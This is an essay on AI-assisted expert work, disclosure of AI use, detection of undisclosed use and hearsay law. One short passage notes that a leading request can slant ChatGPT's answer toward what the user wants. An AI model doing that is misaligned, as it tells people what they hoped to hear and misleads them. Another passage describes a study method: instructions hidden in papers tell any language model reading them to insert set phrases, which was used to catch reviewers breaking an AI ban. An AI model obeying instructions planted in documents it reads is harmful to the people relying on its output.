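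Reviewers like these would help the plant manager much less than he might hope. If ChatGPT is right 90 percent of the time and three engineers each independently catch a third of its errors, the odds that an answer they all accept is right are about 30 to 1. The odds were 72 to 1 with engineers who catch half.

It is unclear how much of this was automation bias. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation had no baseline for how many errors they would have made when writing their own replies or reviewing a nurse's. Some might have overlooked ketoacidosis anyway, in which case the draft did not mislead them. Workload and fatigue may also have contributed.

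Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, people may check better AI systems less carefully, though patients could still be safer. In the simulation, 22 percent of the drafts were faulty and physicians let two-thirds of those through, so about 15 percent of the replies went out with an error. If a better system made errors in only 2 percent of its drafts, and physicians who rarely saw an error missed nine out of ten, only 1.8 percent of replies would go out with an error. But the physicians would catch a tenth of the errors rather than a third, so their approval would add less to the reliability of the AI system's drafts.

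Records from real clinics offer some evidence against unchecked use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4 percent of AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that drafts were little used in real-world pilots and nearly always needed editing before they were sent. These health professionals were clearly not sending whatever the system wrote, though the usage figures don't show whether they caught the errors in the drafts they did use.

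Checking also takes time. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages, which found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. A doctor in that position can stop using the drafts, but if she keeps using them, they save her time only if she doesn't check them properly.

### Forgetting which ideas came from AI

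Some people don't disclose what an AI system contributed because they have come to think of it as their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, in a test they hadn't been told to expect, they read the sentences again and said whether each idea and each sentence was their own work or came with AI support.

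| | Right about the source of the idea | Right about the source of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Own idea, own sentence** | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| **AI idea, own sentence** | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| **Own idea, AI sentence** | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| **AI idea, AI sentence** | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own words, they mostly claimed the idea as their own, and their accuracy was below chance. They probably judged where the idea came from by how the sentence was written. More than half said that features such as tone and grammar helped them decide, and a sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. In the two mixed cases, they were about as confident in their wrong answers about the idea as in their right ones.

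An engineer who rewrites ChatGPT's explanation of a fault, perhaps because she is conscientious, may later sincerely believe that she thought of it, and then she cannot disclose where it came from. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people who make this mistake may also treat a document as more reliable than it is.

The experiment did not compare AI partners with human ones, and people also mistake human collaborators' ideas for their own. An engineer would probably remember the source of a conclusion that decided a lawsuit better than participants remembered the source of one of 40 suggestions about plastic. She may also have chat logs, as Autenrieth did, but she would only think to check them if she doubted her memory.

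### What disclosure costs

People who do remember using AI have a reason not to mention it, since others may trust them less if they do. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, comparing trust in people who did and did not disclose AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that disclosure lowered trust every time. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

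Trust in people who disclosed AI use still fell when they said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* (obhdp, 2025), a summary from the journal that published the experiments. But trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the penalty to a belief that people ought to do their work themselves. Someone who discloses AI use seems to work in an unusual way, to be less committed to the job, and to present work that may not reflect her own judgement. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, describes an earlier experiment with similar results, in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 lay people in the United States about a researcher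 who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants trusted the researcher less and expected less accurate results if the helper was a language model, so they were not objecting only to delegation.

Some of this loss of trust may be reasonable. A client who pays for an engineer's judgement has reason to care whether ChatGPT supplied it. Mirończuk notes that Niszczota and Conway's participants weren't told whether the researcher had verified the output, and they may have assumed that she had not. Merely stating that a human had reviewed the work didn't restore trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but anyone can say that. It might help more if the engineer told the client which figures she checked, and against what. The loss of trust is harder to defend when an engineer who checked everything suffers it for disclosing her use of AI, while a colleague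 who copied everything avoids it by not disclosing his.

### When disclosure raised trust

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found something different. They showed 69 readers with expertise in machine learning the abstracts of research papers. Humans wrote some of the abstracts, a small Llama model from Meta wrote others from the full papers, and the same model edited human-written abstracts to produce the rest. About half the readers knew which kind they were reading, while the others had to guess. Readers rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

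| Abstract | Average trust, readers who had to guess | Average trust, readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by AI** | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| **Written by a human** | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| **Written by a human, edited by AI** | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency raised trust even in abstracts that AI had written entirely, but the difference for those abstracts was only 0.03 points, which is far too small to support that conclusion. The tests they report compare each score with zero, not the two groups with each other. The gains were much larger for the other two kinds of abstract, both of which started from human writing.

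The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed AI use with people who did not, and hearers who are told nothing often assume that a person did the work. Akpinar and colleagues' comparison group had to look for signs of AI, which probably made them suspicious of every abstract. Telling readers that a human had written an abstract removed that suspicion and so raised their trust, even though there was no AI use to disclose. These readers also judged abstracts, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants judged people who had admitted using AI. The experimenters provided the information about authorship, so no author got credit for candour or blame for taking a shortcut.

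The audience may matter too. All of Akpinar and colleagues' readers had used language models, and 39 percent belonged to a group that strongly favoured disclosure. But the audience can't be the whole explanation, because Schilke and Reimann found that a positive view of technology only slightly reduced the penalty. The form of the disclosure also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, found that only some disclosures of AI use lowered readers' trust.

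An engineer whose client assumes she works without AI has more to lose by disclosing its use than one whose client already suspects it in every report. If suspicion spreads, the penalty for disclosure may shrink. Schilke and Reimann say in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that nobody yet knows whether it will fade.

### The reasons people give

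A survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, cited in Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), suggests two reasons besides fear of losing trust why researchers don't disclose their use of AI: they decide for themselves that it was appropriate, and they come to see it as normal. People may be readier to give these reasons than to admit that they are afraid of looking lazy, so a survey could understate the fear.

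Professionals in *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, gave similar reasons for not disclosing AI use. One asked whether he should also tell people when his secretary had written a letter. The comparison works only if he decided what the letter would say, including any opinion in it. Another thought disclosure unnecessary once "the human reviewer has already validated and removed those risks". In Biro and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 physicians likewise considered the AI drafts safe to use, but 19 had let at least one error through.

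Disclosing AI use can also take time and put a researcher at a disadvantage. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that collecting and tidying up hundreds of prompts may take many hours and add nothing to the paper. It predicts that rules requiring this would lead some otherwise honest researchers not to disclose their AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi raise the concern that disclosing the use of AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that a researcher is not a native English speaker, which some may hold against her.

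Many researchers who think AI use should be disclosed don't disclose their own. In a survey reported in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025), only 28 percent of those who considered disclosure necessary had ever done so in their research, though some of the others may have had nothing to disclose.

### Why silence pays

Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an engineer 18 points of her client's trust out of 100, in line with the investors in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Suppose also that exposure by someone else would cost her 60 points. If she keeps quiet and has a 5 percent chance of exposure, she can expect to lose 3 points on average. In general, silence pays if

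chance of exposure < cost of disclosing ÷ cost of exposure

With these numbers, it pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 30 percent.

Her readers are unlikely to expose her just by reading closely. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers recognised only 3 of 33 AI-written abstracts as such and attributed 20 to humans. They also suspected at least some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts they judged, so they were more likely to suspect an honest writer wrongly than to recognise an AI-written abstract.

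Her client, meanwhile, can't tell which answers most need checking. Suppose again that an engineer takes 40 of every 100 answers from the weaker ChatGPT, and that eight of those and three of her own are wrong. The plant manager has time to check 40 answers and will find any error in the ones he checks. If she tells him which answers came from ChatGPT, he checks those and misses only her own three errors. If she doesn't, he has to pick 40 at random and misses 6.6 errors on average.

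Silence about using AI does less damage when the system is more accurate. If ChatGPT were right 98 percent of the time, the manager would do best to spend his time checking the answers she wrote herself. He would be left with 1.8 errors if he knew which answers those were, and about 2.3 if he had to choose at random.

Engineers who use AI are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each keeps more trust by not disclosing it, whatever the others do. If they all disclosed it, none would lose work to a colleague who hid their AI use, and their clients would know what to check. But an engineer who discloses before the others do is the only one to lose trust. Schilke and Reimann warn that this rewards concealment and punishes people who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good.

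Requiring disclosure changes this only if people expect enforcement, and they can comply without revealing much. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to one machine learning conference, saying that a language model had only polished the writing. That may have been true of some, but a reader learns little from a statement that so many authors seem to have copied. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* calls this kind of disclosure "theatre".

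Requiring disclosure may even make people less careful. In experiments with an image generator, *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* found that most creators who expected their AI use to be disclosed left the work to the AI system. They feared that audiences would not recognise their contribution. An engineer might similarly see little point in spending a day checking ChatGPT's analysis if her client will regard it as ChatGPT's work anyway. But she has a better reason to check it than an artist has to keep adjusting a picture, because she will have to answer for any mistakes.

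### Experts with careers at stake

None of these experiments put anyone's career at risk. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation knew that no patient would receive their replies. With real patients, they might read more carefully because a missed blood clot could kill someone and lead to a lawsuit, or less carefully at the end of a long clinic with forty more messages waiting. The simulation does not show which effect is stronger.

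Rating someone's trustworthiness is also very different from deciding whether to hire them. A client who has worked with an engineer for ten years has better evidence about her than one sentence disclosing AI use, so the disclosure might do her very little harm. A new engineer competing for a first contract could lose it over a small drop in trust. Schilke and Reimann's percentages are averages and do not predict what would happen to either engineer.

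High stakes could also reverse the incentive. If exposure would end an engineer's career, and so harm her fifty times as much as disclosure would, she is better off staying silent only if the chance of exposure is below 2 percent. Researchers cannot ethically measure that harm by exposing real engineers at random. The chance of exposure is also hard for her to judge. The prompts behind Autenrieth's report came out because of a lawsuit, and most reports never reach a court. Exposure is more likely once something has gone wrong, so an engineer who trusts ChatGPT's answer too much will probably also underestimate the risk of not disclosing it.

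## How often AI use goes undisclosed

Researchers can't count undisclosed AI use directly, so they estimate it by looking for signs of AI in the text, surveying people, or comparing the number of papers that disclose AI use with an estimate of how many used it. Each method is prone to large errors, and different methods can give very different estimates for the same work.

### Running articles through a detector

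Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran 7,251 articles from the journal *JAMA Network Open* through a commercial detector that estimates whether AI produced more than a tenth of a text. The detector flagged none of the articles from January 2022, but 11.2 percent of those from March 2025. It flagged 195 articles in total, and only six of these (3 percent) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing.

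The detector makes mistakes in both directions. Before chatbots were common, it flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of each month's articles, and most of those were probably false alarms. It also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed help from a language model, though some of these may have contained too little AI text to reach the threshold.

Because of these errors, the true share of articles written with AI help is very uncertain. If the detector flags every AI-assisted article and 2.2 percent of the others, AI helped write about 9 percent of the March 2025 articles. If it flags only 40 percent of AI-assisted articles, as it did among those that disclosed AI use, and none of the others, the share is 28 percent. Fifteen articles are far too few to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

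False alarms also make authors look more secretive than they are, since someone who never used AI has nothing to disclose. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flagged articles would be false alarms. The six disclosures would then still be only about 5 percent of the remaining 125.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used another detector, Pangram, on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as wholly or partly AI-generated. They then examined 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure by the author in 193. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. False alarms seem to be less of a problem here, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published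 before December 2022.

Opinion pieces are the part of a newspaper most like expert testimony, because readers often care who is speaking. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged about 4.5 percent of opinion pieces for AI use, but only 0.7 percent of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces. Russell and colleagues also found an apparently AI-generated quotation in an article that Pangram classed as human-written. The reporter had probably received the quotation from the person quoted and may not have known it was AI-generated.

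AI detectors classify text by its wording, not by who supplied its claims. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews of research papers, in which the detectors frequently classed a person's review as machine-written after a language model had polished it. A detector might therefore flag an engineer's report of her own findings because ChatGPT had tidied the prose, but miss a report in which she had reworded ChatGPT's analysis.

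### Counting words across millions of papers

Other researchers look for sudden changes in vocabulary across a whole literature. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that the share of papers containing "additionally" grew by no more than 9 percent in any year up to 2022, then by 20 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Gray estimated how many 2024 papers would have contained at least two of eight such words, including "crucial" and "pivotal", if earlier trends had continued. The actual number was about 731,000 higher, a difference equal to 12 percent of that year's papers. Papers containing at least two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no such jump, which suggests that the increase did not come from the database indexing more text.

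The estimate depends heavily on which marker words are counted, and other sets gave surpluses as low as 2.4 percent. Authors also adapt their wording. After researchers publicised several telltale words in spring 2024, those words stopped spreading or became rarer, while less well-known ones kept increasing. The method cannot identify any particular paper as AI-assisted because, as Gray puts it, "sometimes, humans simply *do* write like that".

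Gray compares this estimate with the number of papers in the Web of Science database that visibly disclose help from a language model. The running total rose from 1,221 in August 2024 to 4,647 a year later. AI use was also growing, and Gray thinks disclosure may only have kept pace with it. Of the 4,647 papers, 1,551 were articles from 2024, a year for which the database holds about 2.6 million articles. If one in ten of those had help from a language model, about one in 170 of the AI-assisted articles disclosed it. The search misses disclosures that the database did not record, but it would have to miss a great many for disclosure to match use.

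He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate reached 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. But He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have much effect.

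In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville says of authors' failure to disclose AI use, "I would describe it as a lie." That is fair if an author gives a false answer about AI use on a form, but too strong if she only used AI to correct her grammar, since many publishers exempt copy-editing from disclosure.

### What the disclosures contain

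Disclosure is much more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had disclosure policies. They then searched papers from two of those 35 for disclosure statements. They found them in 64 percent of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference (12,577 of 19,525), and in 40 percent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference (1,290 of 3,216). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the statements, and its results matched those of human readers on all 100 papers they checked.

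Most of these statements concern uses of AI that readers care little about. At ICLR, 96.5 percent mentioned editing the paper and 2.1 percent mentioned generating synthetic data. The 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed rated disclosure as usually necessary for synthetic data and rarely necessary for editing. Far more papers need editing than need synthetic data, so the difference does not prove that authors were hiding the more serious uses.

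Of the surveyed researchers, 71 percent expected a disclosure to say that the authors take responsibility for the work. This was missing from 77 percent of the ICLR statements and 98 percent of the EMNLP ones. Mohapatra and Pruthi find this concerning, but authors who put their names to a paper are already responsible for it.

Adding the sentence doesn't prove much either. The identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions says that the authors take "full responsibility" for the manuscript. Pangram classifies that statement as AI-generated. If that classification is right, a chatbot wrote the acceptance of responsibility in all 95 submissions.

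ICLR made an AI-use section mandatory for its 2027 conference. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read this section in 160 submissions, and none said that no AI was used. One mentioned AI only as part of its method. Of the others, 61 reported help with the text at most, 37 help with code, and 37 help with the research itself, such as interpreting results. The remaining 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Most of the statements also accepted responsibility. The new rule probably explains much of the change from the previous year, although researchers were also using AI more.

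Even mandatory disclosure statements can be vague. Some authors wrote that AI had helped with "data generation" without saying which data, or that it had "assisted" with work it may have done almost entirely. Leysen and colleagues classified each unclear statement at the lowest level of AI involvement it could describe, so AI may have done independent research in more than 24 of the papers.

A missing statement is harder to interpret when disclosure is optional. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 preprints posted in two areas of mathematics during one week of September 2026. In 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics; in eight, only for things like language or figures; and in six, they said they had not used it. The other 85 had no statement, and a reader cannot tell how many of those authors used AI. According to Abrishami's *In August,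 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4%*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose about sixfold between April and August 2026. Mathematicians may have started using AI more, become more open about it, or both.

### Asking researchers

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers worldwide in 2026. Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74 percent were unclear about when to disclose AI use, and only 36 percent kept records of it. Nearly half of journal authors did not fully acknowledge how much they had used AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

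Some researchers who don't disclose their AI use may never have been asked about it. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that among 1,119 respondents who had published a journal article in the past year, 42 percent said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40 percent said it had not, and 18 percent weren't sure. But one respondent admitted trying to "make sure my AI use is undetectable" because the rules were unclear.

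The true share of researchers who don't fully acknowledge their AI use is probably higher than the survey suggests. Respondents may be reluctant to admit concealment, and Zindulka and colleagues' experiment showed that people also forget which ideas came from AI. Most researchers keep no records that would correct such a mistake. However, researchers who agree to answer questions about disclosure may not be typical.

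### One ban, three estimates

Organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, prohibited some reviewers from using language models at all. Kim and colleagues describe three measures of how many of these reviewers used them anyway.

| Measure | Sign of AI use despite the ban |
|---|---|
| **Hidden instructions in the papers** | 1.5% of reviews |
| **Anonymous survey** | 22.5% of reviewers |
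| **Pangram** | 47.8% of reviews |

The hidden instructions told any language model that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This test produced almost no false alarms, but it caught only reviewers who uploaded the file and left both phrases in the review. The organisers ran the same test on reviewers they had allowed to use language models for some tasks. In that group, 91.5 percent of survey respondents said they had used one, yet the test flagged only 2.9 percent of reviews, so it caught roughly one user in 30. If it caught the same proportion of those who broke the ban, about 47 percent of reviews in the group banned from using language models involved one, which is close to Pangram's figure.

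That agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation treats reviews and reviewers as interchangeable and assumes that people breaking a rule are no more careful than people following one. The survey figure is probably too low, because the survey left out the reviewers the organisers had already caught and respondents had a reason to deny breaking the rules. Pangram's tendency to flag polished prose matters less than usual here, since the ban also covered polishing.

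The organisers assigned papers to the ban at random, and the ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates. They accepted 27.0 percent of the papers whose reviewers were all under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. This is weak evidence that AI use does no harm, because many reviewers ignored the ban and so both groups used AI a good deal. Among reviewers assigned at random to one policy or the other, Pangram classed 48 percent of reviews as human-written with the ban and 35 percent without it.

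### Undisclosed use and unchecked claims

Authors who don't disclose AI use may still have checked what it produced. Russell and colleagues, unusually, tested the claims as well as the text. They checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written, and found invented or false claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Newspapers evidently published many of the AI-generated articles without a proper check. Some of the difference may be due to the newspapers themselves, since AI use was much more common at small local papers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind.

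In the Oxford survey, 80 percent of researchers said they always cross-check AI output. At ICML, 83.7 percent of reviewers who used language models said they had verified the output very or extremely carefully. These self-reports deserve some scepticism, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed many errors.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists rather than relying on what they said they did. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers without writing back, for example by running code from ChatGPT to see whether it worked.

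Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers who had used language models whether they stood behind their reviews. About 83 percent stood behind all the substantive claims, and the other 17 percent did not, even though the conference held them fully responsible for every word. This is the most direct evidence here of people submitting claims they would not defend. But Kim and colleagues did not ask reviewers who had worked without AI, some of whom may also have doubted what they wrote.

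### What would show a decline in answerability

Somebody has to challenge experts to find out whether they can defend their claims. De Bie came closest to doing this when he emailed the researchers behind all 152 preprints. He had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated, when he wrote up the results. But he had asked for statements about AI use, not explanations of the proofs, and many people ignore unsolicited email.

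A better test would be to pick one claim at random from each of several hundred signed reports and ask the expert how she knows it. She would have to answer live and without AI, because a written answer might show only that she can put the question to a chatbot. Among ICML reviewers who were allowed some AI use, 15 percent said they had used a language model to deal with authors' replies to their reviews. Examiners who did not know which experts had used AI would record whether each expert gave reasons, named someone else who could, withdrew the claim, or did none of these. Even honest withdrawals would matter if they became much more common, because clients would then have less reason to rely on signed reports.

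The test also needs a comparison, since experts could not always defend their reports before chatbots existed. Transcripts of old depositions and doctoral examinations would give some idea of how well people used to answer. It would be cleaner to assign experts at random to work with or without AI, make sure they comply, and question both groups afterwards. If 80 percent of those working without AI could defend a claim and only 70 percent of those using it could, a study would need about 300 experts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The examiners should also record whether each claim was true, because experts who use AI might be right more often but less able to say why.

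## Why courts exclude hearsay, and when they admit it

Courts have long made witnesses explain in person how they know something. The hearsay rule supports this by excluding many statements from people nobody can cross-examine. The rule has dozens of exceptions, which matter outside court because each rests on a reason for relying on a second-hand claim. Some of those reasons fit AI answers better than others do.

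### What counts as hearsay

The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* sets out the US federal rules. Hearsay is a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. Rule 802 bars hearsay unless a federal statute, another rule of evidence or another Supreme Court rule allows it.

In a lawsuit over a gas leak, a foreman might testify, "The technician told me the sensor wasn't connected." If the plaintiffs offer this to prove that the sensor wasn't connected, it is hearsay, because its value depends on a technician who isn't there to answer questions. If they offer it only to prove that someone had warned the foreman, it isn't hearsay, because he heard the warning himself and the lawyers can question him about it.

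Only a person can make a statement under these rules, and the drafters' note on Justia says that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one". A police dog's bark and a computer's output therefore fall outside the hearsay rule, as Sevier (2023) explains in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) set aside for further study a proposed separate rule for machine-generated evidence. The reasons behind the hearsay rule and its exceptions may apply to an AI answer even where the rule does not.

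### The testimonial triangle

When the foreman repeats the technician's remark, the jurors have to infer the state of the sensor from it. In *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974), the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe drew this reasoning as a triangle, with one side leading from the technician's words to his belief and another from his belief to the state of the sensor. The first inference can be wrong if he was insincere or his words were ambiguous, since "not connected" could mean unplugged or merely offline. The second can be wrong if he misremembered which sensor he looked at or misread the wiring.

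An inference can depend on someone's beliefs even when he says nothing directly about the matter. Tribe's example is a nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, in 1971. James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. A juror might infer that the test was reasonably safe, but only by assuming that Schlesinger thought so and that he was right. Either assumption could be wrong, since he seems to have wanted to calm public fears and may have forgotten or misread some of the data. Readers make a similar inference when they trust a report because an engineer signed it. They assume that she wouldn't risk her reputation on it unless she believed it, and wouldn't believe it unless she had checked it.

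A witness in court takes an oath, speaks in front of the jurors, and answers the other side's lawyer. The oath mainly discourages lying, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Jurors are also supposed to spot lies by watching her, though people are bad at detecting them. Cross-examination can expose all four faults. A lawyer could ask the technician what he meant by "not connected", who pays him, how many sensors he serviced that day, and whether he opened the casing. If only the foreman testifies, the lawyer can test what the foreman heard and remembers, but not what the technician saw.

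An engineer who repeats a figure from ChatGPT adds a second triangle to her own. The top corner, which stands for the speaker's belief, may be empty in ChatGPT's case, since philosophers dispute whether it believes anything, but all four faults of human testimony have counterparts in its answers. "About 2 percent" is ambiguous if nobody says whether it means volume or weight. ChatGPT may have no wish to deceive, but a request to show that 3M was 0 percent at fault can slant its answer as much as a motive to lie would. It can confuse propylene with propane, as a person with a poor memory might. And it never inspected the gas detectors in Houston, so it depended on whatever Autenrieth typed or uploaded.

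Tribe argues that information about a speaker's eyesight or tendency to lie can change how closely the speaker's words go with the facts. He says this holds even if a sceptic is right that beliefs are irrelevant and that an inference from words to facts depends only on how often the two go together. Likewise, whether or not ChatGPT has a mind, what the engineer showed it and how she worded her question affect how likely its answer is to be right. A lawyer who knows she used it can ask her about both. Questioning ChatGPT itself is a weaker test, because the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it, it writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and its explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

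### Accuracy or fairness

Lawyers disagree about whether the hearsay rule exists to make verdicts accurate or to make trials fair. Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 treason trial, recounted in *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015), raises both concerns. The Crown relied on a confession by Raleigh's alleged co-conspirator, Lord Cobham, who was imprisoned nearby. Raleigh believed that Cobham had retracted the confession and asked the court to bring him in. The Crown refused, partly because Cobham might retract it in court. Its only live witness, a boat pilot, testified that someone in Lisbon had told him Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat, and the jury convicted Raleigh in less than fifteen minutes.

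Raleigh's jurors might have given the confession and the gossip more weight than they deserved, which is the concern behind the accuracy rationale. Under the fairness rationale, Raleigh had a grievance even if he was guilty, because his accuser never had to face him. A person who receives a relayed AI claim can likewise complain that it is probably wrong and that nobody will answer for it.

Justin Sevier, a law professor, tested whether jurors overvalue hearsay. He had 687 people read about a theft of CDs from a music shop, in which a bystander testified that the shop's manager had identified the thief by his red hat. Some participants learned of a flaw in the bystander, for instance that he was Swedish and sometimes mixed up English colour words. Others learned of a flaw in the absent manager, for instance that he had left his glasses on the counter. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants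 rated the defendant's likely guilt at 4.45 when neither man had a flaw, 3.64 when only the bystander had one, 3.88 when only the manager had one, and 3.13 when both did. The scores for a flawed bystander and a flawed manager did not differ significantly, so participants seem to have taken the absent man's flaws about as seriously as the witness's.

In a second experiment, 149 people read about a robbery that a shop's stock boy had seen. He either testified himself, or his account reached the jury through up to three other people. Nobody cross-examined the witness. The last column gives the verdicts as approximate percentages, converted from the odds Sevier reports.

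| Who testified | Likely guilt, 1 to 7 | Would convict |
|---|---|---|
| **The stock boy** | 5.48 | 72% |
| **The manager, who heard it from him** | 4.31 | 57% |
| **The owner, who heard it from the manager** | 3.21 | 45% |
| **The co-owner, who heard it from the owner** | 2.51 | 21% |

When Sevier repeated this experiment in 2023, participants again found the evidence weaker with each retelling. In another experiment that year, he varied the reason for using hearsay. Participants rated an eyewitness account at 5.51 out of 7 when the eyewitness testified, 4.69 when an emergency operator repeated it because the eyewitness had died, and 3.83 when she repeated it because the prosecutor wanted to shield the eyewitness from cross-examination.

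These results make it hard to argue that jurors accept hearsay uncritically, but jurors may not discount it by the right amount. By Hooper's formula, three retellings that are each 90 percent reliable would preserve the stock boy's account about 73 percent of the time, so participants may have been too suspicious of the co-owner.

A bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI is that Sevier's participants always knew they were reading hearsay. A plant manager who hears "It's about 2 percent" doesn't know there is anything to discount. If people can weigh second-hand claims sensibly, that is a reason to tell them when a claim is second-hand.

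Sevier wants to rebuild the rule around fairness. He presented 122 people with a trial modelled on Raleigh's. When the accuser testified and was cross-examined, 52.5 percent were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2 percent when the Crown used the accuser's written confession instead. Of those dissatisfied with the second version, 65.5 percent mainly blamed unfairness, compared with 79 percent in an earlier study of his. However, most of the dissatisfied participants in the new study complained in their own words about the lack of cross-examination, which serves fairness by letting the accused challenge his accuser and accuracy by exposing mistakes. A treason trial is also likely to bring fairness to mind. Someone who needs a flammability limit to set an alarm would probably care more about whether the limit was correct.

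### Reasons for trusting second-hand claims

Saltzburg (2016), in *Rethinking the Rationale(s) for Hearsay Exceptions*, counts 37 provisions of the federal rules that admit out-of-court statements as evidence that what they assert is true. The drafters justified most of the exceptions by saying that the statements were reliable. Saltzburg thinks necessity and foundation matter about as much as reliability. He uses "foundation" to mean enough background information for jurors to judge the statement themselves.

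Business records are admissible if employees make and keep them as a regular part of their work. Saltzburg's first reason for this exception is necessity, since even a small shopkeeper can't remember every sale, but most businesses also need their records to be right. A technician who logs every sensor he services has a routine and a duty to his employer, and the next technician may notice if the log is wrong. ChatGPT also answers questions routinely, but OpenAI doesn't rely on its figure for propylene to run the business, and an engineer who asks once has no routine for catching a bad answer. A plant that ran the same AI check on every detector each month, and sent someone to inspect a sample of them, would have much more of the routine and checking that make business records trustworthy.

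Autenrieth's draft had none of this, because he requested it for a lawsuit. Saltzburg makes a similar point about what patients tell their doctors, which courts usually admit. Patients who want treatment have good reason to be honest, but those who want the doctor as an expert witness have reason to exaggerate.

Courts also admit stock prices and similar published figures on which the public or a particular trade generally relies. Saltzburg considers this one of the best examples of an exception that rests on reliability. Anyone can compare one source's prices with another's, and a publisher that keeps making mistakes is unlikely to stay in business. This reasoning fits ChatGPT's figures less well, even though many engineers rely on ChatGPT. Readers of a price list all see the same list, so a correction that one of them prompts helps the rest, whereas ChatGPT answers each engineer privately.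 Comparing its answer with Claude's is a limited check, because AI models share many errors. The reasoning would fit better if an AI system produced a fixed table of flammability limits that the whole trade used and corrected.

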